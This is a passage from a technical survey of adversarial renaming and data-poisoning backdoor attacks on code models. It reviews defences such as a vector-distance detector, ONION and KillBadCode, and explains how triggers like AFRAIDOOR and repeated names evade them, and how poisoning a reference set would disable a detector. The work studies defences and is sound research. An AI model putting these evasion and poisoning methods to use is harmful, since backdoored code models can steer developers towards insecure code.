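| Hide all variable names from the trained model | No | 79.98 | 100% | 100% |
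| Train without variable names | Yes | 90.40 | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Yes | 94.98 | 68.80% | 99.33% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Yes | 85.12 | 13.59% | 31.07% |
| Vocabulary of 100,000 names | Yes | 98.99 | 2.61% | 19.64% |
| Vocabulary of 50,000 names | Yes | 98.00 | 3.18% | 20.01% |
| Vocabulary of 10,000 names | Yes | 92.66 | 6.56% | 31.13% |

Hiding all variable names makes both attacks impossible, since renaming a variable no longer changes the model's input. The 100% robustness means only that these attacks cannot change the predictions, which may still be wrong. A model trained without names learns to use other clues, so its F1 is about ten points higher than that of a model trained with names but tested without them. Training without names still reduces accuracy on clean code far more than the distance detector does.

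In adversarial training, the model learns from both the original and an attacked version of each method in the training set. The researchers created the attacked version with a single step of their own search, and training took about three times as long. The trained model was slightly less robust to untargeted renaming than the distance detector and lost more F1 on clean code, but it was more robust to dead code. For targeted renaming, the detector did better on six of the ten labels and adversarial training on the other four, including `load`, where it reached 88.29%.

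This comparison probably makes the detector look more effective than it is. Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker had access to the victim model but not to any detector in front of it. Attacks on the adversarially trained model could therefore use the gradients of its retrained weights, while attacks on the model protected by the detector did not account for the distance test.

For adversarial fine-tuning, the researchers first trained code2vec as usual and then gave it one pass over attacked methods only. This worked much worse than they expected, possibly because the model lost some of its ability to process clean code during that pass and learned too little about the many other names an attacker could choose.

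### Why rarity alone is a poor signal

Limiting the vocabulary is a simple way to filter out rare names. The researchers retrained code2vec with a limited number of names and replaced all others with the "unknown" token. They expected frequent names to be less likely to mislead the model because it sees them often enough to learn stable vectors for them. The filter gave almost no protection against renaming. The models with the two larger vocabularies were slightly less robust than the original. With 10,000 names, F1 on clean inputs fell by more than seven points and robustness rose by about half a point.

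An attacker can evidently find enough misleading names among the common ones. The default settings in the code that Yefet and colleagues released also suggest this. They allow up to 1,301,136 vocabulary entries but restrict the attacker to 100,000 of them. If those are the most frequent names, limiting the vocabulary to 100,000 removes none of the names the attacker was using.

Work on code2seq, a related model that splits names into words, suggests why common names can be so effective at misleading models. In *STRATA*, Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly (2020) found that words that appear more often in the training data have longer vectors, except for the most frequent words, whose vectors are short. Words with long vectors misled the model most. About 90% of the vectors had barely moved from their random starting values during training, so the researchers expected those words to have little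 influence on predictions.

In one test, renaming a variable to a single word repeated five times changed 77.3% of predictions when the word was drawn at random from all 180,355 in the vocabulary, and 84.5% when it was drawn from the 10,000 most frequent. Names that don't look odd can also change the prediction. In a method that adds up a list of numbers, renaming `total` to `answer`, which a rarity filter would let through, changed the prediction from `sum` to `getInt`.

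The distance detector has an advantage here because it compares a name with its surroundings, and a common name can be out of place. But distance measures more than fit. If $a$ is the average of the other vectors and $z$ is the vector of the suspect name, then

$$\|a - z\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|z\|^2 - 2\,a \cdot z$$

When the other vectors point in different directions, they partly cancel out and $a$ is short, so most of the distance comes from the length of $z$. In the two-dimensional example, the detector would replace a name at (3.5, 3.5), which points in the same direction as the average, because its distance is 4.2. It would keep a name at (−1, −1), which points the opposite way, because its distance is only 2.1.

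If code2vec's vectors behave like code2seq's, the detector may therefore work partly because effective adversarial names have long vectors. Springer and colleagues suggest that a defender could use these statistics to judge whether a name is adversarial. Nobody has shown how much of the 74.35% comes from vector length and how much from a poor fit with the other names.

### From code2vec to newer models

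The most serious limit of the experiment is that the attacker didn't know about the detector. The distance test uses code2vec's vectors, which an attacker with access to the model's gradients normally has too. Such an attacker could compute each candidate name's distance in advance and discard any above 2.7. Some attacks already select similar names for other reasons. The attack in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) ranks substitutes by how close their vectors are to the original name's and keeps the closest. The detector also replaces at most one name, so an attacker could rename two variables and leave at least one misleading name in place.

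The clean F1 covers only methods that code2vec had already named correctly. A defence can't improve the results on those methods, and the score doesn't measure how replacing names would affect the rest. Yefet and colleagues also tested their defences only on code2vec, not on the two graph networks they had attacked. Those networks build a name's vector from its characters, so an attacker can invent names such as `scsqbhj`, and the distances might behave differently.

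code2vec dates from 2019, but misleading names still work on much newer systems. *NameTrap* (2026) used chosen variable names to steer six AI coding agents towards insecure code. The attack succeeded in 31.1% of cases on average, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones.

No published study appears to have repeated the distance test on a transformer, the type of network behind CodeBERT and current large language models. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) tested three other defences: removing comments and similar text, taking a majority vote over copies of the code with randomly changed names, and adversarial fine-tuning.

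The test would need some redesign to work on a transformer. code2vec looks up one fixed vector per name, but a transformer usually splits a name into pieces and recomputes their vectors at every layer from the surrounding code. A defender would have to choose a layer, combine the pieces' vectors, and set a new threshold. In later layers, the information from the surrounding code could make a misplaced name either easier or harder to separate from its neighbours.

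Some later methods also replace one bad name but find it differently. *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (2023) describes a six-identifier program that a CodeBERT-based classifier misclassified. Of the six, only `a1_selection` corrected the prediction when replaced. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) uses a fine-tuned language model to find unnatural names and suggest better ones.

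*Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (Ghannoum and Ghafari, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a transformer's vectors could reveal the attack. Its classifier, trained on vectors from code2vec, CodeBERT and the word-vector model FastText, recognised samples made with the attack by Yefet and colleagues with 93.1% accuracy. Across all four attacks in the study, CodeBERT's vectors alone gave 92.5% accuracy and code2vec's alone 81.6%. CodeBERT's vectors therefore contain a usable signal, but the classifier needed examples of attacked code to learn it, so its accuracy doesn't show that a simple distance would work. Ghannoum and Ghafari compared the classifier with only one existing detector, ONION, which deletes words one at a time and checks how the perplexity changes.

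## Can deleting one token at a time expose what the attacker added?

*ONION* needs only a language model that can compute perplexity, whereas the distance detector needs the victim model's own name vectors. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) designed ONION for ordinary text, to keep triggers from activating backdoors in models that classify film reviews, tweets and news articles. Most attacks on such models inserted a word or sentence unrelated to the surrounding text, such as the trigger `cf` in "I really love cf this 3D movie". Deleting `cf` makes the sentence fluent again and lowers its perplexity.

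### One deletion, one score

ONION first computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text. It then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains without word $i$. The word's suspicion score is the drop:

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

If the score exceeds a threshold, ONION removes the word before the text reaches the victim model. Qi and colleagues used GPT-2 as the language model and set the threshold as low as they could without hurting the victim model's accuracy on clean text.

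Suppose an attacker has renamed `tax` to `mstyleids`, producing the line `double mstyleids = vatRate * price;`. Suppose also that `vatRate` is a sensible name but rare in the language model's training data. The perplexities in this example are invented.

| Deleted token | Perplexity of the rest | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | |
| `double` | 36 | 4 |
| `mstyleids` | 24 | 16 |
| `=` | 52 | −12 |
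| `vatRate` | 22 | 18 |
| `*` | 47 | −7 |
| `price` | 41 | −1 |
| `;` | 44 | −4 |

At a threshold of 10, ONION flags `mstyleids` but also `vatRate`. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the innocent name has the higher score.

On text, such mistakes do little harm. Qi and colleagues used ONION to defend a BERT model that judged whether film reviews were positive, with a single rare word as the trigger. ONION removed about 76% of the triggers and reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 38%. Only 56% of the words it removed from attacked sentences were triggers, and it removed at least one word from 29% of clean sentences. Most of the words it removed by mistake were rare. Even so, accuracy on clean sentences fell by less than one point, presumably because a review still expresses the same opinion without one rare word.

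Deleting a token disrupts code more than natural language, because the program often no longer parses. If a defender uses the scores to clean a training set, each false positive removes a whole sample.

### How length affects the score

Let $H$ be the cross-entropy of a snippet with $n$ tokens, and let $s_i$ be the number of bits by which deleting token $i$ reduces the snippet's total surprise. Since $p_0 = 2^H$, the suspicion score is

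$$f_i = 2^H\left(1 - 2^{-(s_i - H)/(n-1)}\right)$$

The score is positive only if the deletion removes more bits than the average token contributes. If the average is 3 bits and the deletion removes 12, the score is 4 in a ten-token line, 0.49 in a 100-token snippet and 0.05 in a 1,000-token file. A fixed threshold therefore suffers from dilution, as a whole-snippet score does. The ranking of tokens by score within one snippet is unaffected, because $n$ and $H$ are the same for all of them.

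Long inputs have been a problem in natural-language text too. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION failed on IMDB, a collection of long film reviews. ONION's running time also grows with length, since every word requires another run of the language model.

The factor $2^H$ makes the score depend on how natural the snippet was before the deletion. Perplexity is never below 1, so no score can exceed $p_0 - 1$. With a threshold of 10, ONION cannot flag anything in a snippet whose perplexity is 11 or less, however strange one of its names is.

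### CodePoisoner and a filter that flagged half the clean code

In *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) tested ONION as a way to clean training data. They built an attack tool, CodePoisoner, with four kinds of trigger. Three use names, expressions or statements that the attacker picks in advance. The fourth uses CodeGPT, a language model with GPT-2's design that was trained on code, to write a new snippet to suit each program. For comparison, they used BadNet, an attack taken from research on text, which inserts `cf` at a random position in the code.

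In the experiments, 2% of the samples in each data set were poisoned. ONION computed perplexity with CodeGPT and used a threshold of 10, tuned on a validation set. The paper reports detection rates and precision, which can be used to estimate how many clean samples ONION flagged.

| Attack | Example of a trigger | Detection rate | Precision | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | `cf` | 72.0% | 2.8% | 51% |
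| Renaming | `testo_init` as a method name | 56.1% | 2.1% | 53% |
| Rewritten constant | `(4+6)×2` | 58.2% | 2.2% | 53% |
| Dead code | `int ret_Val_;` | 47.1% | 1.8% | 52% |
| Snippet written by CodeGPT | Different in each sample | 10.5% | 0.4% | About 50% |

In a set of 10,000 samples, 200 of them poisoned by the renaming attack, ONION detects 112 of the poisoned samples. Its precision is 2.1%, so it must have flagged about 5,340 samples in all, including more than 5,200 of the 9,800 clean ones. This is only slightly better than discarding each sample with a 50% chance.

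ONION did clearly better than chance only against BadNet, and a defender doesn't need ONION to stop that attack. A stray `cf` breaks the syntax, so a simple parser caught every BadNet sample with no false alarms. It caught none of CodePoisoner's samples, because they all compile.

ONION flagged the trigger snippets written by CodeGPT far less often than it flagged clean code. CodeGPT also computed the perplexity, so the code it added was bound to be predictable. The snippets probably also lowered the perplexity of the whole sample, making any one token less likely to exceed the threshold. An attacker who doesn't know the defender's language model might not evade ONION as well.

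In one of the paper's examples, an attacker escapes detection by changing a method's name to `ParseFunction`. Deleting the name raised perplexity, because a method definition without a name is stranger than one with an unexpected name, so ONION gave the trigger a low suspicion score.

Li, Li and colleagues proposed CodeDetector, which tests how a token affects a model instead of how natural the token is. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and uses the model's gradients to find the tokens that most influence its predictions. CodeDetector then inserts each of these tokens into a set of test programs. If a token lowers the model's performance by at least 30%, CodeDetector treats it as a trigger and flags every training sample that contains it.

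CodeDetector caught all the poisoned samples from BadNet and from the three kinds of preset trigger, with a precision between 73.5% and 99.5%. It caught only 40.8% of the samples with generated snippets, at a precision of 37.7%, because no trigger recurs in them. It took 1 hour and 8 minutes to process 46,680 samples, while ONION took 4 hours and 23 minutes. Sun and colleagues, however, describe CodeDetector as effective against single-token triggers but not multi-token ones.

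### AFRAIDOOR and triggers that change with the input

CodePoisoner's renamings reuse the same few names. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AFRAIDOOR, an attack that chooses names separately for each program. The attacker trains a small model on clean code and hides all the local names in a program. For each name, the attacker uses the small model's gradients to choose a replacement that pushes its prediction towards a target output, much as in the search by Yefet and colleagues. A victim model trained on such samples learns to associate names of this kind with the target output.

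The researchers poisoned 5% of a set of Python functions and attacked three models, CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5, on two tasks. On code summarisation, the backdoor made the model describe any function with a trigger as one that safely loads training data from disk. On method name prediction, it made the model predict "Load data". They compared AFRAIDOOR with two dead-code triggers from earlier work: a fixed `if` statement whose condition is never true, and statements that a small grammar generates in varying forms.

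They used ONION to rank the tokens in each attacked function by suspicion score, without applying a threshold. If a trigger had ten tokens, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens belonged to it. The table shows the average share of trigger tokens found this way for code summarisation, using perplexity from three models.

| Trigger | CodeGPT | CodeBERT | Victim model |
|---|---|---|---|
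| Fixed dead code | 41.6% | 29.4% | 29.5% |
| Dead code from a grammar | 21.3% | 22.7% | 27.1% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 13.2% | 21.6% | 19.2% |

Most of the top-ranked tokens were not part of the trigger, whichever trigger was used. Picking tokens at random would find about 10% of a 12-token trigger in a 125-token function, which is roughly the average length in this data. On method name prediction, the shares with CodeGPT and CodeBERT were all between 13% and 21%. Two of the CodeGPT figures are identical to those for summarisation, which suggests a copying error. The paper's introduction also reports detection rates of 91.30% and 89.00% for ONION on the dead-code triggers, but these match the paper's results for another defence, spectral signatures.

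This test favors ONION by using the length of the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't know. It also leaves out clean code. Some token always ranks first, even when nobody has tampered with the program, so these results cannot yield a false alarm rate.

Yang and colleagues then deleted the highest-ranked tokens from each attacked input and checked whether the backdoor still produced the target. Deleting a single token disabled the fixed trigger nearly every time, even though the ranking had found fewer than half of its tokens. The model had learned one exact sequence, so breaking it anywhere was enough. Against the grammar's triggers on summarisation, one deletion prevented the target output in only 3.33% of cases, but five deletions prevented it in over 95%. On method name prediction, one deletion worked in 74.93% of cases and two worked in over 95%. AFRAIDOOR was much more resistant,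 and deleting five tokens instead of one made little difference. This attack spreads its signal over many names, so the rest of the trigger remains.

The experiment counted the defence as successful whenever the model didn't produce the target output, even if the model's description of the function was wrong. The paper reports no results for clean functions with their highest-ranked tokens removed.

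Spectral signatures, a defence that flags training samples with unusual internal representations, caught about 95% of the samples with either kind of dead code on the summarisation task. It caught only 1.4% of AFRAIDOOR's samples on that task and 29.8% on method name prediction. After this filtering, AFRAIDOOR still succeeded 93% of the time on summarisation and 77% on method name prediction, while the success rate of the dead-code attacks fell to 10–12%. Activation clustering, which splits the data into two groups according to the model's internal activity, did not isolate the poisoned samples from any of the three attacks. With 5% of the data poisoned, the smaller group contained 36% to 48% of all samples, and at most 12% of that group was poisoned.

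People did no better on AFRAIDOOR. Three software engineers each searched 375 functions per attack for poisoned ones. They found all the fixed triggers and 89% of the grammar-generated ones, but only 4% of AFRAIDOOR's. One engineer ended up marking code that looked messy.

### Looking for watermarks

Model owners sometimes plant a backdoor in their own model as a watermark. If a suspected copy responds to the trigger, that is evidence that it was stolen. The watermark is useful only if a thief cannot find the trigger, so *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses ONION to test how well four watermarking schemes hide their triggers.

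They deleted five words at a time instead of one, moving the window along the input, and flagged a phrase if its removal lowered perplexity by more than 1.0. They then took the ten phrases with the largest drops and divided the number of trigger words in them by ten. The paper does not name the language model. For code summarisation on CodeXGLUE, with 5% to 15% of the data watermarked, the scores were:

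- 0.035 to 0.078 for CodeGuard, the researchers' own scheme, which replaces single letters with lookalikes from other alphabets.
- 0.109 to 0.135 for CoProtector, which inserts the word `protection`.
- 0.174 to 0.224 for CodeMark, which rewrites calls such as `C()` as `C.__call__()`.

These scores are hard to interpret as detection rates. If each input contains one trigger word and ONION finds it every time, the score is only 0.1 when the word counts once, and higher when several overlapping phrases contain it. A score of 0.109 might therefore mean that ONION found most of CoProtector's triggers or only a small share. CodeGuard's low scores are also weak evidence that its triggers would stay hidden from a determined thief, who could search for letters from the wrong alphabet without any language model.

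The fourth scheme, ModMark, changes the vocabulary the model uses to split text into tokens. The researchers computed the perplexity of each of the four trigger tokens without any surrounding code, and one stood out as anomalous. Four tokens are too few for a meaningful rate, and without context the test measures how rare a token is rather than whether it fits the program.

### Why the planted token doesn't stand out

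ONION scores a token by how much less surprising the rest of the code becomes when that token is deleted. Deleting an inserted word from text leaves no gap, but deleting a renamed variable breaks the syntax, because the grammar requires a name there. The surprise of the broken syntax offsets some of the benefit of removing the odd name. A type name, or a keyword such as `final`, can often be deleted without making the line invalid, so it may score higher than a planted name.

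Repetition hides a name even more effectively. Suppose a 100-token snippet averages 3 bits of surprise per token, and the attacker's name occurs four times. Under a neural language model, the first occurrence contributes 12 bits and the others 2 bits each. If ONION deletes the first occurrence, the second becomes the first and now contributes 12 bits. The total falls by only 2 bits, less than the average token contributes, so perplexity rises slightly, from 8 to 8.06. Deleting all four occurrences would remove 18 bits and lower perplexity to 7.66, if we ignore the damage to the syntax.

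Dead code works in a similar way. In `raise Exception("Fail")`, `raise` makes `Exception` easy to predict, and deleting either leaves a fragment that may be harder to predict than the whole statement. Sun and colleagues trained a language model on code especially for ONION, examined its scores for a snippet with a grammar-based trigger, and also concluded that token-by-token scoring was ineffective. Whole sentences cause the same problem in text. On the film reviews, ONION cut the attack success rate by 62 points when the trigger was a single rare word but by only 24 when it was a fixed sentence.

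Tokenisation can also split a single name this way. For example, `testo_init` may become `testo`, an underscore and `init`. Deleting `testo` then leaves `_init`, which still looks like a name and retains part of the trigger's surprise.

Some triggers contain no odd token. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) notes that ONION does poorly when the trigger is a particular sentence structure. In code, ONION would presumably do just as poorly with reordered parameters or a reversed `if` statement.

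### Deleting or replacing more at once

One possible remedy is to delete several tokens together. Qi and colleagues tested this on text, using two search algorithms that look for the best combination of words to remove, but these took longer than single deletions and worked no better. The result may not carry over to code, because many of the triggers in their tests were separate words and repeated names were not an issue.

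Replacing every occurrence of a name with a neutral one and measuring the change in perplexity would suit renaming attacks better than deleting single tokens. The syntax stays intact, all the tokens in a name change together, and no remaining occurrence of the name can keep perplexity high. The detector could also check only identifiers, which would prevent false alarms from keywords and punctuation and require one run of the language model per name instead of one per token. It would still flag an unusual but legitimate name such as `vatRate`. Nobody appears to have tested ONION's score on code with these changes.

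For dead code, it makes sense to delete a whole statement at a time. This usually leaves valid code, but if the planted statement is a very common one, deleting it would raise the program's average surprise, and the detector would rank that statement among the least suspicious lines.

Another method, Deletion, also removes words one at a time but checks whether the victim model's response changes. According to *Probe before You Talk* (2025), it can handle only single-word triggers. With a longer trigger, the words left after each deletion could keep the backdoor active.

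A better language model might help, but the AFRAIDOOR study's comparison of two models was inconclusive. CodeGPT ranked the fixed trigger's tokens higher than CodeBERT did, but CodeBERT was better at finding AFRAIDOOR's names. All the detailed results on code come from small models of that generation. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) switched to the larger CodeLlama-7B, but *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) still used CodeGPT, on written instructions for a coding assistant rather than on programs.

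ONION's best recent result also comes from instructions. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) tested defences for models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, from a description of the circuit. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded about 89% of the time on average. ONION reduced this to 11.9% on the ResBench benchmark, the best result among the existing defences. On the other benchmark, VerilogEval, paraphrasing the prompt worked better. The paper attributes ONION's success to ResBench's shorter prompts, as expected from the formula for the suspicion score.

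## Does it help to add up the evidence across a training set?

ONION scores each snippet separately, so a harmless rare name can look more suspicious than a trigger. Someone cleaning a training set can instead look for tokens that make code less natural across many samples, since a trigger has to recur for the model to learn it. Sun and colleagues used this idea to build a detector called KillBadCode.

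### From single deletions to a total per token

KillBadCode works in four steps:

1. It trains a 4-gram model on about 2,000 clean snippets in the same programming language as the suspect data. This takes a few seconds.
2. It splits each suspect sample into tokens, computes the sample's cross-entropy, and then deletes one token at a time, as ONION does. If a deletion lowers the cross-entropy, it records the drop. It ignores any rise.
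3. It adds up the drops for each distinct token over the whole data set.
4. It treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers and removes every sample that contains any of them.

If $D$ is the suspect data, $H(s)$ the cross-entropy of a sample $s$, and $H(s_{-i})$ its cross-entropy without token $i$, the total for a token $t$ is

$$\Delta(t) = \sum_{s \in D}\;\sum_{i:\, s_i = t} \max\bigl(0,\; H(s) - H(s_{-i})\bigr)$$

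The method removes whole samples because deleting only the trigger would leave the attacker's false label in place. The model would still train on, for example, a vulnerable function labelled as safe.

The next table shows invented totals for a set of 50,000 samples, 500 of which contain the trigger `rb`.

| Token | Samples in which deleting it helps | Average drop in bits per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
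| `rb` | 500 | 0.04 | 20 |
| `vatRate` | 1 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| `hex` | 30 | 0.10 | 3 |
| `ctx` | 900 | 0.03 | 27 |

`vatRate` is fifteen times as suspicious as `rb` when judged by single snippets, and any threshold low enough to catch `rb` would also catch `vatRate` and `hex`. `rb` has a far higher total than either of them. But `ctx`, a harmless abbreviation that was rare in the clean snippets by chance, has an even higher total. KillBadCode would still find the trigger, `rb`, because both `rb` and `ctx` make the top ten, but it would also remove every clean sample containing `ctx`.

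KillBadCode ranks tokens by how suspicious they are but has no test for whether an attack took place. The number of tokens it selects is fixed in advance, so it would pick ten "triggers" even from a data set that nobody had poisoned.

### Do triggers leave a trace?

Before building the detector, Sun and colleagues tested whole-snippet perplexity with an n-gram model on Devign, a collection of C functions labelled as defective or not. Poisoning raised the scores, but not enough to pick out individual poisoned functions. The dead-code trigger, `if (rand() < 0) print("fail");`, raised them more than `rb` did, which the researchers thought was because it has more tokens.

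They also compared `rb` with the ordinary name `hex`. In one snippet, deleting `hex` lowered perplexity more than deleting `rb`. But when they summed the changes over all the snippets, the total drop was much larger for `rb`.

Developers sometimes leave dead code in their programs too, so the researchers compared 20 clean snippets containing such code with 20 snippets containing dead code inserted by an attacker. They measured perplexity with and without the dead code. The difference was 0.150 for the attackers' code and −0.267 for the developers', so the developers' lines apparently made their programs more predictable. The researchers attribute this to developers writing such lines to suit the surrounding code.

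Twenty snippets of each kind is a small sample, and the comparison may use a loose definition of dead code. *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reprints the example of a developer's dead code, which comes from a function that calculates discounts and prints "No discount applied" when the discount type is "none". That line would run in ordinary use, so it isn't dead code in the strict sense.

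### Twenty poisoned data sets

The main experiment combined five poisoning attacks with four tasks: finding defects in C, recognising clones in Java, searching Python code and repairing Java bugs. One attack attaches the short token `rb` to a name, and a second attaches one of five such tokens. A third inserts a fixed line of dead code, and a fourth inserts a dead line that a grammar generates for each sample. The fifth is CodePoisoner's renaming attack. Sun and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training samples in each case.

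The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

| Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| KillBadCode | 100% | 6.8% | 5 to 43 minutes |
| ONION | 31.5% | 71.3% | 17 to 43 hours |
| Activation clustering | 30.5% | 29.5% | 37 minutes to 25 hours |
| Spectral signatures | 8.9% | 7.1% | 36 minutes to 25 hours |

KillBadCode caught every poisoned sample in all 20 cases. Its false alarm rate averaged 6.8% across them, although the paper's abstract gives the average as 8.30%. Activation clustering and spectral signatures flagged poisoned samples hardly more often than clean ones. They also require training a model on the poisoned data, which takes up most of their running time.

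When ONION used the language model CodeLlama-7B, it flagged clean samples more than twice as often as poisoned ones, which is worse than chance. Flagging 71% of samples at random would have caught about 71% of the poisoned ones. Perhaps the researchers counted a poisoned sample as caught only if ONION identified the trigger.

Spectral signatures caught between 0% and 45% of samples with dead code here, compared with about 95% on code summarisation in the AFRAIDOOR study. That study used different tasks, and it poisoned 5% of the data, which may have made the poisoned samples easier to recognise.

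Sun and colleagues also tried CodeDetector. Its code was not public, so they wrote their own version, which got poor results. They left the figures out of the paper because CodeDetector's developers had not checked them. Yuan and colleagues later reported a detection rate of 0% on three of the tasks and at most 3.33% on code repair, whereas Li, Li and colleagues had reported 100% for most of their triggers. Yuan and colleagues' figures need checking, because some match other methods' results exactly. For example, CodeDetector's false alarm rates on code search range from 1.11% to 20.31%, the same as KillBadCode's.

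### Which clean samples it removes

KillBadCode's false alarm rate depends heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Defect detection | Clone detection | Code search | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rb` in names | 3.81% | 2.50% | 1.11% | 0.53% |
| One of five tokens in names | 5.18% | 11.98% | 1.38% | 1.44% |
| Fixed dead code | 3.03% | 2.86% | 3.10% | 1.53% |
| Dead code from a grammar | 14.88% | 12.39% | 4.69% | 2.67% |
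| Renaming | 23.43% | 15.58% | 20.31% | 3.77% |

The Devign training set has 21,854 samples, about 219 of them poisoned. At a false alarm rate of 23.43%, KillBadCode removed roughly 5,070 clean samples along with those 219, so only about 4% of the samples it removed were poisoned. The paper reports a precision of 77.56% for this case, which would be roughly right only if poisoned and clean samples were equally common.

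The more varied triggers probably cause more false alarms because their recurring parts are ordinary tokens. A grammar can vary the numbers and messages in the dead code it generates, but it reuses words such as `if` and `print`. Tokenisation may also split a planted name into pieces that occur in harmless names. If such a token reaches the top ten, every clean sample containing it is removed.

Ignoring rises in cross-entropy may make this worse. Suppose that deleting a common token lowers cross-entropy in half the samples and raises it by the same amount in the other half. These changes should cancel out, but KillBadCode counts only the drops, so the token's total grows as it appears in more samples.

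Losing these samples reduced the models' performance only slightly. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT on the filtered data, its accuracy on defect detection was 61.65%, compared with 63.50% for a model trained on clean data and 61.90% for one trained on the unfiltered poisoned data. On clone detection, its F1 was 97.93, compared with 98.71 for the model trained on clean data.

The filter also stopped most of the attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 100% to 4.00% on clone detection and from 99.24% to 33.53% on defect detection. The latter is close to the 30.82% for the clean model, which often misclassifies defective functions as safe even when they contain no trigger. Results were similar for StarCoder-1B, a larger model.

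One code repair result seems inconsistent with a perfect detection rate. The attacker wanted the model to output a function called `evil` that shuts the program down. After filtering, the attack with five possible tokens still succeeded 15.18% of the time, but it never succeeded on the clean model. If KillBadCode had removed every poisoned sample, the model would have had no examples of `evil` to learn from.

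### Why a simple language model works better

Sun and colleagues replaced the 4-gram model with two neural ones and repeated the test on Devign, using a trigger attached to names.

| Language model | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gram | 100% | 3.81% | 20 minutes |
| CodeBERT | 59.87% | 65.24% | 6 hours 33 minutes |
| CodeLlama | 100% | 92.87% | 21 hours 18 minutes |

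They explain that a neural model can use the rest of the snippet to make its predictions, so one strange token affects it less than it affects a 4-gram model. On average, `rb` had about 12 times as much effect on the 4-gram model's score as the next token on the list. With CodeBERT, `rb` had the same effect as `oid` and less than `Context`, `Map` and `True`.

The 4-gram model's small training set may matter as much as its short context. Programmers write `rb` when they open a file to read binary data, so it appears many times in the training set of a model trained on a huge collection of code. It may not appear at all in a training set of 2,000 snippets, but many harmless names will be missing too.

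Of the n-gram models tested, with $n$ from 2 to 6, the 4-gram model gave the best results. As the number of tokens KillBadCode selects increased from 5 to 25, the detection rate stopped improving at 10, while the false alarm rate kept rising.

The choice of tokeniser made a much bigger difference. Switching from CodeLlama's tokeniser to CodeBERT's lowered the average detection rate on Devign from 100% to 8.37%. The researchers say that CodeBERT's tokeniser cuts code into larger pieces, so it can miss small triggers. For instance, if a tokeniser kept `credential_rb` and `buffer_rb` whole, KillBadCode would add up their scores separately and never get a large total for `rb`. Larger pieces don't obviously explain why detection of the fixed dead code also fell, to 8.31%, since that line is the same in every poisoned sample.

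### How much clean code, and how clean

On the code repair data, using more clean snippets improved both the detection rate and the false alarm rate up to about 2,000 snippets, after which Sun and colleagues saw little change. The choice of snippets also made little difference. With three random selections, KillBadCode caught every poisoned sample each time, and the average false alarm rate was between 2.19% and 2.47%.

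The clean code can come from a different source than the suspect data, so a defender could use a public benchmark. On clone detection, the false alarm rate was 2.50% with clean code from the same collection and 3.81% with Java code from another, and the detection rate was 100% in both cases.

But the sample must be free of the attacker's trigger. When Yuan and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the supposedly clean snippets, which would be ten in a sample of 2,000, the detection rate on the code repair data fell from 100% to 0.11%. Once the n-gram model has counted sequences containing the trigger, it assigns the trigger a higher probability, and deleting it may not lower the cross-entropy at all. An attacker who can place a few files in a popular benchmark could disable the detector this way.

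The researchers suggest splitting the clean set into several parts, training a separate model on each, and discarding any part that produces a different list of triggers. This would help if the poisoned snippets were all in one or two parts. It would help less if the attacker had spread them evenly, because all the models would then have seen the trigger.

### Smaller sets and rarer triggers

The size of the suspect set had little effect on detection. Sun and colleagues ran KillBadCode on samples of the code repair data, from 1,000 snippets up to the full 46,680, with `rb` as the trigger. It caught every poisoned snippet at every size, with a false alarm rate below 2%. If 1% of the smallest set was poisoned, as in the main experiment, ten copies of the trigger were enough for KillBadCode to detect it.

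They also varied the share of poisoned samples from 1% to 50%, again without missing any. They tested nothing below 1%, although *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) found that backdoors remain a serious threat when less than 0.1% of the data is poisoned. Having fewer poisoned samples lowers a trigger's total but not the totals of harmless tokens. In the invented example, cutting the poisoned share from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the total for `rb` from 20 to 2, below that of `hex`.

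### Triggers designed to look natural

Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode against two attacks designed to avoid raising perplexity. The first is based on MixUp, a method for text. CodeBERT proposes a word that fits the context, and the attacker blends that word's vector with the vector for `rb` to choose the trigger. In the second, BadCode-PPL, the attacker tries five short tokens on the variable names in a snippet and keeps the combination with the lowest perplexity.

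KillBadCode caught 96.48% of the MixUp samples and 94.93% of the BadCode-PPL samples on average, with false alarm rates of 5.40% and 7.05%. But neither attack directly targeted the sum of evidence across the training set. BadCode-PPL makes the trigger less conspicuous in each snippet but still chooses from only five tokens, so at least one of them must recur often. It also measures perplexity with CodeBERT, while the defender uses an n-gram model.

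The few poisoned samples that escape detection could still be enough for an attack to work. On code search, KillBadCode missed 5.69% of the BadCode-PPL samples. If 1% of the 251,820 training samples were poisoned, about 143 poisoned samples would remain, or roughly 0.06% of the data. The paper doesn't report how often either attack succeeds after filtering.

An attacker could also choose a trigger that is common in clean code. Sun and colleagues tried `get`, which appears in 61.48% of the Python snippets in the code search data. Poisoned code looked more natural with `get` than with `rb`, with an average perplexity of 2.49 compared with 3.34. But the attack no longer worked. The attacker's snippet appeared on average 52.14% of the way down the search results with `get`, no higher than it would with a clean model, compared with 4.71% with `rb`.

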